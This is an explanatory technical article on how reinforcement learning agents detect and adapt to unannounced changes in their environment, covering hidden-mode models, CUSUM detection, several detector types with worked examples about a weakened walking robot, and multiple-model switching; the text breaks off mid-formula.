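# How reinforcement learning agents detect and adapt to environment changes they are not told about

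## What does it mean for an environment to change without telling the agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most of its algorithms assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed, both while the agent learns and afterwards. Real environments often change, as when a motor wears out, a robot picks up a load, or the morning rush in an office building gives way to a quiet afternoon. Researchers call such environments non-stationary. In many of them nobody tells the agent that the rules have changed, so it has to detect the change from its own experience, work out whether it has met the new situation before, and adjust what it does.

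The standard mathematical description of a fixed environment is the Markov decision process. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a list of five items, $\{S, A, T, R, \gamma\}$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, a state records such things as the angles and speeds of its joints, and an action sends each motor a command between −1 and 1. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, usually called the dynamics, gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It describes the physics of the robot and the floor. The reward function $R(s,a)$ rewards the agent for, say, staying upright and moving forward. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state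 depends only on the present state and action.

The agent acts through a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Training is often divided into episodes, which are runs of limited length after which the agent starts over. For episodic training, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as the undiscounted sum of rewards.

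*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) models a changing environment as a family of processes $M_z$, with one active at a time. The processes share the same states and actions but may differ in their dynamics $T_z$ and reward function $R_z$. The index $z$ identifies the active process, which changes at certain time steps called change points. The agent observes states and rewards, but not $z$ or the change points. Each $M_z$ is a regime, meaning one stationary version of the environment. Other authors call it a "context", "mode" or "task".

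Suppose now that the walking robot's motors lose half their strength. The simulator applies half of whatever the agent commands, so the new dynamics are $T_{\text{weak}}(s'|s,a) = T_{\text{full}}(s'|s,a/2)$. The agent can detect the change only from what follows its actions, because any single state, such as a bent knee, looks the same with a weak motor as with a strong one. An engineer who knew of the fault could double every command up to 0.5 and get the old motion back exactly. Commands above 0.5 can't be doubled because the motors accept nothing beyond 1, so the robot also needs a partly new gait.

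### What happens to an agent that carries on regardless

How much return an unchanged policy loses when the environment changes depends heavily on the agent's body. Hong, Park and Pesaranghader (2026), in *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model*, took controllers trained on intact simulated bodies, weakened the motors, and ran the controllers without further learning, 20 times per condition. A walker scored 985 out of a possible 1,000 at full strength, 958 with motors 30% weaker and 705 with motors 40% weaker. Weakening the motors by 30% reduced a running cheetah's return from 856 to 350 and a one-legged hopper's from 567 to 6.7. The size of a physical fault is therefore a poor guide to how much return the agent will lose.

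An agent that simply keeps training after a change does not always recover. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) halved the walker's motor strength and tested an agent that learns a world model (a deep environment model that predicts in a compressed state) and trains its policy inside it. The agent's average return was 172 over the first 30,000 simulation frames after the change and 173 over the next 60,000. Yang attributes this to the replay buffer, the store of past transitions on which the agent keeps training, which held about 150,000 transitions from before the change. When gravity rose by half instead, the same kind of agent climbed back to about 900, roughly its earlier level, without any special treatment. When gravity doubled, it stayed near 260. These figures come from a single task, and the runs all branch from one trained starting point, so the exact threshold between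 recovery and failure is uncertain.

Learning the new gait brings a second problem. A single policy that sees only the state gives the same command in a given state whether the motors are healthy or damaged, but the two regimes need different commands. Suppose the best command in some posture was 0.3 with healthy motors and is now about 0.6. Training on new data moves the policy towards 0.6, so when a technician repairs the motors, the robot pushes about twice as hard as it should. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on a mixture of old and new data tends to produce a command around 0.45, which is wrong in both regimes. This is called negative transfer.

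Alegre and colleagues exposed a simulated half-cheetah, a running robot, to joint faults, headwinds and new target speeds in turn. An agent with one environment model and one policy performed worse each time it met a new regime, and again when conditions like the earlier ones returned, because it had kept nothing specific to them. A common measure of forgetting, in the notation of Pan and colleagues, is $\max(p_{i,i} - p_{N,i}, 0)$, where $p_{i,i}$ is the score on task $i$ just after learning it and $p_{N,i}$ is the score on that task after all $N$ tasks. If a walking robot scored 0.95 with healthy motors, then 0.40 with healthy motors after a period with weak ones, its forgetting would be 0.55. Reducing forgetting usually slows new learning, a conflict known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

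### Kinds of change

Any part of a Markov decision process can vary with time. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) puts a time index on every component, including the discount factor and the observations. A narrower definition, reviewed in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), limits change to the rewards, the dynamics and the observation function, which turns the true state into what the agent sees.

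Each of these changes makes a different part of the agent's past experience unreliable. If the robot's owner wants a faster walk, the reward function has changed, but every recorded motion is still physically correct and only its reward label is out of date. If the motors weaken, the rewards for upright posture and forward speed still apply, but the records of what a command leads to are wrong. If a joint sensor slips by ten degrees, the physics and the goal stay the same, but the policy receives the wrong input. To the agent, a slipped sensor can look very much like a motor fault, and it may take several deliberate movements to tell them apart.

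Changes can also be abrupt or gradual. A gear can strip in one step, or a motor can lose a little strength every week. Run and Ding connect abrupt change with detecting it quickly and suppressing old evidence, and gradual drift with smoothed estimates that favour recent data. Strictly speaking, a slow drift has no change point to find, so any division of it into regimes is an approximation.

Remembering how to act under earlier conditions is more useful if those conditions will return. If a technician will repair a damaged robot, the gait it used before the damage is worth keeping, but if the damage is permanent, that gait is no longer useful. An agent can also cause changes itself. For example, a robot that drives its motors at full power may wear them out sooner. Most methods ignore this possibility. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) describes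 the usual setting as passive non-stationarity, in which past actions don't affect how the environment changes.

### Hidden modes and hidden parameters

Learning is impossible without some regularity in the changes, as Choi, Yeung and Zhang pointed out in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed one of the earliest formal models of the problem. Their example was a lift in an office building that works in a small number of modes, such as the morning rush, the evening rush and the hours between. The lift system cannot observe the mode and can only infer it from the requests that come in. Modes switch at random, whatever the lift does, and usually last a while.

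A hidden-mode Markov decision process is a finite set of Markov decision processes, called modes, that share the same states and actions, plus a matrix $X$ whose entry $X_{mn}$ is the probability that mode $n$ follows mode $m$ at the next step. Because the chance of leaving a given mode is the same at every step, short stays in a mode are more likely than long ones. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a later variant that draws the length of each stay from a separate distribution.

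Choi and colleagues showed that the model is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent has to infer the state from its observations. In this POMDP, the hidden state is the pair of mode and ordinary state, $(m, s)$, and the observation is $s$ alone. The probability of moving from $(m,s)$ to $(n,s')$ is then $X_{mn}\,T_m(s'|s,a)$.

The conversion is correct, but it produces a model with more parameters than necessary. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, the hidden-mode model has $N^2MK + M^2$ parameters and the general POMDP has $M^2N^2K$. The traffic-light problem on which Choi and colleagues tested their learning algorithm has 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, so the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the general POMDP has 1,152. Learning the smaller model took less data to reach a given accuracy, and it was feasible with several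 hundred states, where learning the general one did not finish in reasonable time. Finding the best policy is still hard, because hidden-mode problems are PSPACE-complete, according to *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020). This means they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

A table of modes suits a lift better than a robot, because a robot's motor strength can take any value and separate modes for 50%, 49% and 48% would be absurd. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris therefore replaced the list of modes with a short vector of hidden numbers, $\theta$, and wrote the dynamics as $T(s'|s,a,\theta)$. Their example is a batter who picks up bats of different weights and lengths. After swinging several, the batter needs only a rough idea of a new bat's length and weight to swing it well. For the walker, $\theta$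 is a single number, 1 for healthy motors and 0.5 for weakened ones, and the agent can learn a good deal about 0.5 from experience at 0.6.

This hidden-parameter process is also a POMDP with two restrictions: it becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once $\theta$ is known, and $\theta$ stays constant for the whole task. Later versions drop the second restriction. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets $\theta$ change within an episode.

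Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) state in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* that every non-stationary Markov decision process is a special kind of POMDP, and that adding the hidden parameter to the state would turn it back into an ordinary Markov decision process that standard algorithms can handle. The difficulty is inferring that parameter.

In the hidden-mode model, the inference has an exact form. The agent keeps a belief $b(m)$, the probability that mode $m$ is active, and after each transition updates it by

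$$b_{\text{new}}(n) \propto \sum_m b(m)\,T_m(s'|s,a)\,X_{mn}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a command should speed up the walker's knee by 0.8 units if its motors are healthy and by 0.4 if they are weak, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot starts out treating the two cases as equally likely, then measures 0.5. That reading is 2.7 times as probable with weak motors, so the probability it assigns to weak motors rises from 50% to 73%. Four such readings raise it to 98%.

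The matrix $X$ strongly affects how quickly the agent can recognize a change. If the designer sets the switching probability to zero, which assumes the motors can never change, then after a thousand steps with healthy motors the agent needs about another thousand steps with weak ones to reverse its belief. If the designer allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch at each step, the belief in weak motors never falls much below one in a thousand, so a few readings can raise it again. Detection methods such as CUSUM, a running sum of evidence with a floor at zero, guard against the same delay.

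### How much is the agent really not told?

Authors describe their agents as adapting without a signal in settings of very different difficulty. A scale with three levels keeps them apart.

The mildest level is *known start*, where the agent knows when a new regime begins but not which regime it is. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assume this explicitly, so the batter knows when the bat is new. For the walker, a technician would press a button after every motor replacement without saying which motor went in. The agent then needs no detector, so it can't raise false alarms, and it can safely treat all data since the last button press as coming from one regime.

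At the level *between episodes*, nobody triggers the change by hand, but the regime can change only when an episode ends. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, each episode brings a new value of the hidden parameter, which depends on the previous value, and the dynamics and rewards stay fixed within the episode. This helps the agent more than it appears to, because an agent that can rely on a whole episode sharing one regime may pool all its data into one estimate. In the walker experiments of Hong and colleagues, that is 500 decisions. Run and Ding warn that if the experimenter also clears the agent's history at the change, such a test measures how fast the agent can start afresh, not whether stale data would mislead it.

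In the full problem, called *any step*, the regime may switch in the middle of an episode. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, study environments that stay fixed for a random length of time and then change abruptly. If the walker's motors fail at decision 250, a method that pools the whole episode averages data from before and after the failure, so its estimate fits neither period. The agent therefore has to infer together both the current regime and how far back its data still come from that regime.

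Even when a paper says the environment can change at *any step*, it always places some limit on when changes can happen. Alegre and colleagues give their agent a warm-up period in each new regime before the detector starts. They argue that some such allowance is unavoidable, because no method could handle an adversary that changes the environment arbitrarily fast.

Experimenters also give agents help that the label does not reflect. Chen and colleagues let their agent use noisy measurements of the hidden context while it trains in the simulator, but not once it is deployed. Yang built a detector for changes at unknown times, but the main comparison of ways to respond triggers each response at the true moment of change, which puts it at *known start*. This is a reasonable design because it separates the quality of the response from the quality of the detection, but it means that the comparison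 for weakened motors, the walker's case, does not test detection. Yang ran the detector in control only for doubled gravity, where it fired 200 to 1,000 frames late with little loss in performance.

### Four decisions

Without a signal, the walker's agent has to settle four questions, and a mistake on one carries over to the next. The first is whether anything has changed. Noise alone makes some steps look odd, and even a real change may not be worth reacting to. With motors 30% weaker, the walker lost less than 3% of its return, so an alarm would have brought little benefit and some risk.

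If something has changed, the agent must decide whether the new regime is familiar, which need not mean identical to one it has seen. For example, Alegre and colleagues' algorithm, which keeps a library of environment models and policies, treated the half-cheetah's headwind as part of the default regime because the wind hardly altered the dynamics and one policy did well enough with or without it.

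The next choice is what to adapt. The weak motors have changed what a command does, but not how a sensor reading relates to a posture, so it may make sense to relearn the dynamics and leave the robot's perception alone. The policy could also change, or it could stay fixed and take an estimate of motor strength as an extra input.

Finally, the agent must decide what to store. A damaged robot's healthy gait is worth keeping if a repair is likely, and old transitions can help or hurt depending on how much the physics has changed. As Pan and colleagues observe, an agent with unlimited memory could keep all its data and train a separate model for every task, but it would still have to work out which model to use.

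## What can an agent measure to notice a change?

A change detector needs a signal, which is a number that the agent computes from its own experience and that should move when the environment changes. It also needs a rule for deciding when the signal has moved further than chance would explain. Researchers have built detectors that use the return, individual rewards, the prediction error of an environment model, or the agent's own behaviour as the signal. These signals differ in how often they update and in which changes affect them.

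| Signal | When a new value arrives | Changes it misses or shows late |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Once per episode or batch of episodes | Any change that leaves the total reward about the same, including one that makes a better policy possible |
| Individual rewards | Every step | Changes in the dynamics, until they bring the agent to states with different rewards; almost everything, if rewards are rare |
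| Prediction error of an environment model | Every step | Changes in parts of the environment that the current policy does not use; changes in the reward, if the model predicts only states |
| Behaviour | Once per batch of trajectories | Changes that barely alter what the agent does and meets; slow drift, if the test compares only neighbouring batches |

The simulated walker lost so little return with motors 30% weaker that ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide the drop. But its knees would respond more weakly to every large command, so an environment model would start to mispredict their motion within a few steps. Quantifying this difference requires a way to count evidence, and CUSUM is the standard one.

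### How CUSUM adds up evidence

E. S. Page published the change-detection method CUSUM (cumulative sum) in 1954, and it became a standard tool in industrial quality control. In the textbook setting, observations come from a known distribution $p_0$ until some unknown time and from another known distribution $p_1$ afterwards. For a reinforcement learning agent, each observation is the next state and reward. The distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$ are then the predictions of two models, one of the old environment and one of the new, given the current state and action.

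The agent scores each observation by its log-likelihood ratio:

$$L_t = \log \frac{p_1(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

The score is positive when the observation is more probable under the new regime than under the old one, and negative when it is less probable. An observation that is twice as probable under the new regime scores 0.69. Because the scores are logarithms, the agent can add them to combine evidence from several steps.

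It doesn't know where to start adding, though. If the change came at step $k$, the observations before $k$ have the same probability whether or not a change followed, so they cancel out. The evidence for a change at $k$ is therefore $\sum_{i=k}^{t} L_i$. CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The agent can compute this without storing any history:

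$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The reset at zero discards a starting point as soon as the evidence from it turns negative, so a long period without change doesn't delay a later alarm.

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio accumulated from any fixed starting point averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The statistician Gary Lorden showed that setting $h = |\log \alpha|$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. Alegre and colleagues, whose algorithm MBCD applies CUSUM to a library of environment models, define that rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm. If $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 steps apart on average, or 20 of the walker's 500-decision episodes.

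After the change, $W_t$ rises on average by the mean value of $L_t$ under the new regime. This mean is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written $D_{KL}(p_1 \| p_0)$. In words, it is the average amount of evidence that one step in the new regime provides against the old one. It is zero if the two regimes produce identical observations, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Since $W_t$ has to climb to $h$ at this average speed, the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the divergence:

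$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D_{KL}(p_1 \| p_0)}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{worst}}$ is the longest average delay over all possible change times, and the approximation becomes exact as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The statistician Tze Leung Lai proved that in this limit no detector with the same bound on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

Suppose a prediction error $x_t$ has mean 0 before the change and mean 1 after it, with normally distributed noise of variance 1 throughout. The formula for the normal distribution gives $L_t = x_t - 0.5$, which averages −0.5 before the change and 0.5 after it. Errors of 0.3, −0.8 and 1.2 before the change give $W$ values of 0, 0 and 0.7. Errors of 1.4, 0.6 and 1.9 after it give $W$ values of 1.6, 1.7 and 3.1. With $\alpha$ at 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 9.21, so the expected delay is 9.21 / 0.5, or about 18 steps.

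If the mean shifts by 0.2, the divergence is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ and the delay is about 460 steps. For normal noise, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect.

Adding up evidence across readings makes detection much faster. A rule that tests one reading at a time, with the same rate of false alarms, would need a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations. It would take about 300 steps on average to detect the shift of 1, and about 4,600 to detect the shift of 0.2.

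In the earlier invented walker example, a command speeds up the knee by 0.8 units when the motors are healthy, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Motors 30% weaker would produce 0.56, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, which CUSUM would need about 13 steps to detect. If the agent watches only its return, detection takes much longer. The weaker motors lower the return by 27 points, but it varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, so the shift is only 0.54 standard deviations and the alarm takes about 63 episodes, or some 32,000 decisions.

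*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, notes that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes a long delay in detecting a change. However, the delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. Making them 100 times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 steps to 1 in a million, lengthens the delay by only 50%.

### Where the textbook assumptions break

An agent seldom knows $p_1$, the new regime's distribution, in advance, and CUSUM may miss the change if the agent guesses badly. A detector designed for a shift of 1 scores each reading as $x_t - 0.5$, so after a real shift of 0.2 the score still averages −0.3 and $W$ keeps returning to zero. The detector misses any shift below 0.5, apart from chance alarms. The designer could aim at the smallest shift worth catching, but a detector designed for 0.2 would take about 51 steps to detect a shift of 1, compared with 18 for the detector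 designed for 1.

Another remedy is to search for the new regime as well as the time of change. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023) gives Lai's version of this test. At every step, it tries all starting points in a recent window with all parameter values for the new regime and keeps the combination with the largest sum. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the worst-case delay approaches $|\log\alpha|$ divided by the divergence, the same as if the new regime were known. The window has to be longer than the delay, so finding the 0.2 shift means searching more than 460 past steps at each new reading. A related approach, Bayesian online change-point detection, keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change.

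Consecutive data also depend on one another, because a robot's posture now is close to its posture a moment ago. An environment model that conditions on the current state and action removes much of this dependence, but returns, raw states and averaged errors retain it. Strong correlation can cause false alarms by counting similar evidence repeatedly, a milder form of what happens when readings are duplicated. If a detector recorded every reading ten times, chance evidence worth 0.92 would add up to 9.21 and trigger the alarm.

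*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews Lai's extension of the theory to dependent data. His result for tests between two hypotheses requires the average log-likelihood ratio per observation to converge quickly to a constant. An agent with a fixed policy may meet that condition, but an agent that is still learning changes which states it visits, and this changes the average.

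The agent also has to learn $p_0$, and a poor estimate can cause false alarms. Suppose an undertrained model makes errors that average 0.6 in a regime where a good model's would average 0. The detector from the worked example would then gain 0.1 per step and raise a false alarm after about 92 steps. Alegre and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each new regime a warm-up period, but the agent has no detector during that period and could miss a second change.

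### Return

A detector that monitors the return is designed to ignore changes that don't affect performance. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020) accept this limit in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* because they consider such changes less important in practice. Their detector, NSD-RL, does not need a model of the environment.

Returns from two stages of training differ even in a fixed environment, because the policy has improved in between. NSD-RL therefore uses importance sampling, which estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. It takes one batch of episodes from the current training iteration and one from ten iterations earlier, and reweights each to estimate the return of the same reference policy. Each reward's weight is the probability of the actions so far under the reference policy divided by their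 probability under the policy that took them. If the environment hasn't changed, the two estimates should agree except for noise.

When the reference policy is far from the policies that collected the data, a few episodes receive very large weights and the estimates vary widely. NSD-RL therefore picks a reference policy close to both data-collecting policies. In a one-state test problem with a target false rejection rate of 5%, the actual rate was 4.6% with a well-chosen reference policy and 16.9% with a badly chosen one.

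A bootstrap test then compares the two estimates, resampling the data to judge how large a difference chance could produce. A counter goes up by one when the test finds a difference and down by one when it doesn't, never falling below zero. The alarm threshold was 3. If the tests were independent, false positives at a 5% rate would take more than 8,000 tests on average to push the counter to 3.

Canonaco and colleagues tested NSD-RL on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. In each, they added a gradually growing error to the speed reading, as a drifting sensor would. Over 50 runs per setting, NSD-RL raised no false alarms and missed no changes, and its average delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 training iterations. Each pendulum iteration consists of 100 episodes of 200 steps, so a delay of 4.26 iterations is about 85,000 steps, during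 which a real machine would perform badly.

To adapt, NSD-RL clears the memory of Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each learning step from averages of past gradients. It also raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.005. The lower rate had kept successive policies similar enough to compare. After the environment changed, returns were generally better with the detector than without it. When the sensor error grew for only 10 iterations, detection was just as fast but made little difference to the return, because the change was too small to matter.

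A return detector works less well when returns are noisy. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two cooperating agents, one of which tells the other which landmark to approach, and changed either the landmark colours or the rewarded target halfway through 40,000 episodes. For each type of change, a statistical test on the raw returns missed it in two of three runs. Their detector, PPR, averages the last eight returns and measures how sharply that average is moving. It reacted after about 250 episodes when the target changed and 260 when the colours changed, but it raised roughly 10 false alarms before the change.

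A simpler version that only averaged the returns looked faster, with delays of 104 and 52 episodes, but it had already raised about 300 false alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. Random alarms at that rate would have detected the change about as quickly.

### Rewards and transitions

An agent receives a reward at every step, so individual rewards can reveal a new reward function much sooner than the total at the end of the episode. But rewards also change when the policy visits different states, so the agent has to compare rewards for the same action in the same state.

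*DARLING* (2026), an algorithm for problems with finite sets of states and actions, keeps a separate reward history for every combination of state, action and step within the episode. For each combination, it also keeps a transition history for every possible next state. A change detector monitors each history. With 8 states, 2 actions and 50-step episodes, that makes 800 reward histories and 6,400 transition histories. A robot with real-numbered joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't use a separate history for each state.

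Context Q-learning, described in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019), instead pools the data into one record, adding the current state, the reward and the next state as a triple at every step. A general-purpose change-point test called ODCP searches the record for a point where the distribution of triples shifts. It checks each candidate point by shuffling the data many times and counting how often an equally strong split arises by chance. Because the triple includes the next state, the test can detect a change in the dynamics before it affects the reward.

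After each detection, the agent switches to another table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. It keeps one table per regime, so it doesn't lose what it learned earlier. The designer has to supply the order in which the regimes occur. For example, the agent must detect when the morning rush has ended, but it is told in advance that the quiet period comes next.

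The main experiment used small, randomly generated problems that changed at step 1,000 of 2,000. When the agent knew both regimes, the average estimated change point was 999, with a standard deviation of 26. When it was still learning with a simple exploration rule, the average was 987, 13 steps before the change. ODCP can therefore accurately locate a change in a record that already contains it, but these figures don't show how many steps the agent has to wait before the alarm.

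Context Q-learning earned an average total reward of 366, against 287 for Q-learning with a single table. Agents that already knew the best policy for each regime and used ODCP only to decide when to switch earned 539. In a traffic-light simulation where traffic volume changed halfway through, the long-run penalty fell from about 1,400 to 1,100.

The statistical argument for using ODCP is weaker than the results. ODCP assumes independent data, and Padakandla and colleagues defend its use by assuming that the process quickly settles into a steady pattern. That would make the triples identically distributed, but successive triples would still be dependent because they share a state. The agent's policy also changes as it learns, which alters the distribution, so the test may signal a change in the environment when only the policy has changed.

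### Prediction error

Errors in an environment model's predictions can signal a problem before the return falls, and in principle they can show which part of the prediction failed. Autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, give a similar error signal without predicting the future.

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, applied this approach to a physical vehicle. They first trained DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm, until its performance settled. During operation, the world model predicts observations and rewards 15 steps ahead, and the agent later compares these predictions with what happened. The agent tracks the average error over all state variables and the average error in the reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the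 agent treats this as a change in the environment.

The rule is simple, and it works best for large, sudden changes. A rolling mean follows a slow drift, so a motor that weakened a little every day might never trigger the alarm. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, noise would exceed three standard deviations in either direction about once every 370 readings. Domberg and Schildbach give neither a false alarm rate nor a detection delay in steps, so their rule is hard to compare with CUSUM.

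When an alarm goes off, the agent starts fine-tuning on its own. The robot keeps operating while the world model learns from the new data and the policy trains inside the updated model. The replay buffer excludes transitions from before the alarm, a remedy that Yang examines in more detail. The agent also stops fine-tuning on its own, once several measures have settled: the reward, the two prediction errors, the losses of the world model and the value estimate, and a measure of how much the policy can still improve.

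In their first experiment, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint in a simulated walker. The reward dropped at once, the alarm followed, and within 10,000 steps most measures were approaching their earlier values. In the second, they cut the speed limits of three motors in one hind leg of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to a third. Its walk stabilised after an average of about 5,000 steps over nine runs. In another run, the measures never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

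The third experiment moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale model car. Prediction errors immediately surged, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes, and fine-tuning ended after roughly 40,000 steps. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels to make them slippery. The reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun in corners, yet the average observation error barely changed. The error in the car's rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging over all variables had probably hidden this.

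This weakness arises because averaging dilutes a change in a single variable. In the worked example, suppose the error shifts by 1 in only one of 20 independent variables and the detector monitors their average. The shift shrinks to 0.05, while the noise shrinks only to 0.22. The divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.025, and CUSUM needs 368 steps instead of 18. Monitoring each variable separately avoids this dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. Alegre and colleagues cite a proof that the delay of a multivariate form of CUSUM does not depend on the number of variables.

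The socks also show why Domberg and Schildbach monitor rewards alongside observations. The car adapted by driving a little more slowly and earned a slightly lower reward. Domberg and Schildbach did not try to preserve the earlier skill, so the car would have to relearn how to drive fast if someone took the socks off.

### Behaviour

A robot moves differently on a mountain path than on a flat road, even if no single reading of its speed or direction looks unusual. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses such differences to detect changes. Its method, BADA, uses a neural network to turn each whole sequence of states, actions and rewards into a short vector, so "behaviour" here includes what happens to the agent as well as what it does.

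After every round of training, BADA compares the new vectors with those from the previous round using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. This distance is still meaningful when the two clouds don't overlap, a case in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be infinite. BADA then pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the distance for each split. It declares a change if few of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one.

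The shuffling adjusts automatically to the scale of the data, but someone still has to choose a significance level, even though Liu and colleagues present the absence of a hand-set threshold as an advantage. At a 5% level, testing after every round would raise a false alarm about once in 20 rounds. Comparing only adjacent rounds also makes slow drift hard to detect, because each round looks much like the last.

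Once BADA detects a change, it adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for moving away from its old behaviour. The term gets more weight when the measured change is larger. This helps if the best new policy is very different from the old one. But a walker with slightly weaker motors needs a gait close to its previous one, so a large weight could do harm. In tests by Liu and colleagues, rewards rose with the weight up to a point and then fell.

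BADA was tested in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game that the agent plays from screen images, with changes to the lighting, the map or the number of enemies. Detection was scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found and has a maximum of 1. BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95 across four scenarios. A detector that compared short-term with long-term rewards scored between 0.35 and 0.80, and ODCP, the test behind Context Q-learning, scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

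BADA scored lowest when the number of enemies fell. Agents that had already learned to fight their way through kept doing so and earned no more reward, although a better policy was now available. This kind of change is hard to detect from the return, and it affected the agents' behaviour only slightly.

Frequent changes were even harder to detect. BADA's F1 score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to policies that had not settled before the next change, so their behaviour was already erratic. The agent needs a stable period to learn what is normal, much as a model-based detector needs a warm-up.

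### Changes that the current policy hides

All the signals so far depend on what the agent does. In the CUSUM formula, the divergence is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits. When the walker's motors drop to half strength, a command that should speed up the knee by 0.8 units speeds it up by only 0.4. The difference is two standard deviations of noise, and CUSUM needs about 5 steps to detect it. With commands a tenth as large, it needs about 460. If the walker never moves the knee, the divergence is zero, and the agent cannot detect the fault however long it waits.

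More generally, Padakandla and colleagues describe how two regimes can have different best policies even when rewards and transitions are the same for every action the old best policy takes. An agent that always follows the old policy then sees the same data before and after the change. Their agent therefore takes a random action some of the time, one step in ten in the experiments. With five actions, a particular neglected action comes up in 2.5% of steps. If each use provides a divergence of 0.5, the expected detection delay is about 740 steps, compared with 18 if the agent used that action at every step. *DARLING* similarly sets aside some episodes in which the agent picks actions at random to test the environment. Both methods lose some reward by taking these random actions.

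An agent can look for a fault more precisely by choosing its tests than by acting at random. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened motor that it doesn't need for its current task but may need for the next one. Their agent sends a short test pulse to one motor and compares the response with its predictions for a healthy motor and a faulty one. It updates the probability that each motor is faulty, then chooses the next pulse that should most reduce the expected loss on future tasks per unit of testing cost.

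The agent separately estimates how much strength the faulty motor has left and scales its commands to compensate. If it is sure that half the strength remains, it doubles the command, up to the motor's limit. For each possible next task, it computes a cautious lower estimate of the return and switches to a safe fallback policy if that estimate is too low. The method assumes that at most one motor has changed and that the agent can predict how healthy and faulty motors respond to a pulse.

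## How does an agent keep several environment models and switch between them?

An agent can keep a model of every regime it has encountered, compare each model's predictions with what happens, and act on the one that fits best. This comparison shows both whether the environment has changed and which known regime has returned, whereas an alarm from a change detector shows only that the current model no longer fits the data. The agent still needs a rule for regimes that no stored model fits, and a policy for each model.

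### Blending a fixed set of modules

In multiple model-based reinforcement learning (MMRL), which Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a fixed number of modules. Each module pairs a predictor, which estimates how the state will change, with a controller, which has its own policy and its own value function (an estimate of the return from each state). The agent doesn't have to commit to one module. After every step it gives each module a weight, called the responsibility signal, that depends on how well the module's predictor has just done:

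$$\lambda_i = \frac{P(i)\,e^{-\|e_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j P(j)\,e^{-\|e_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

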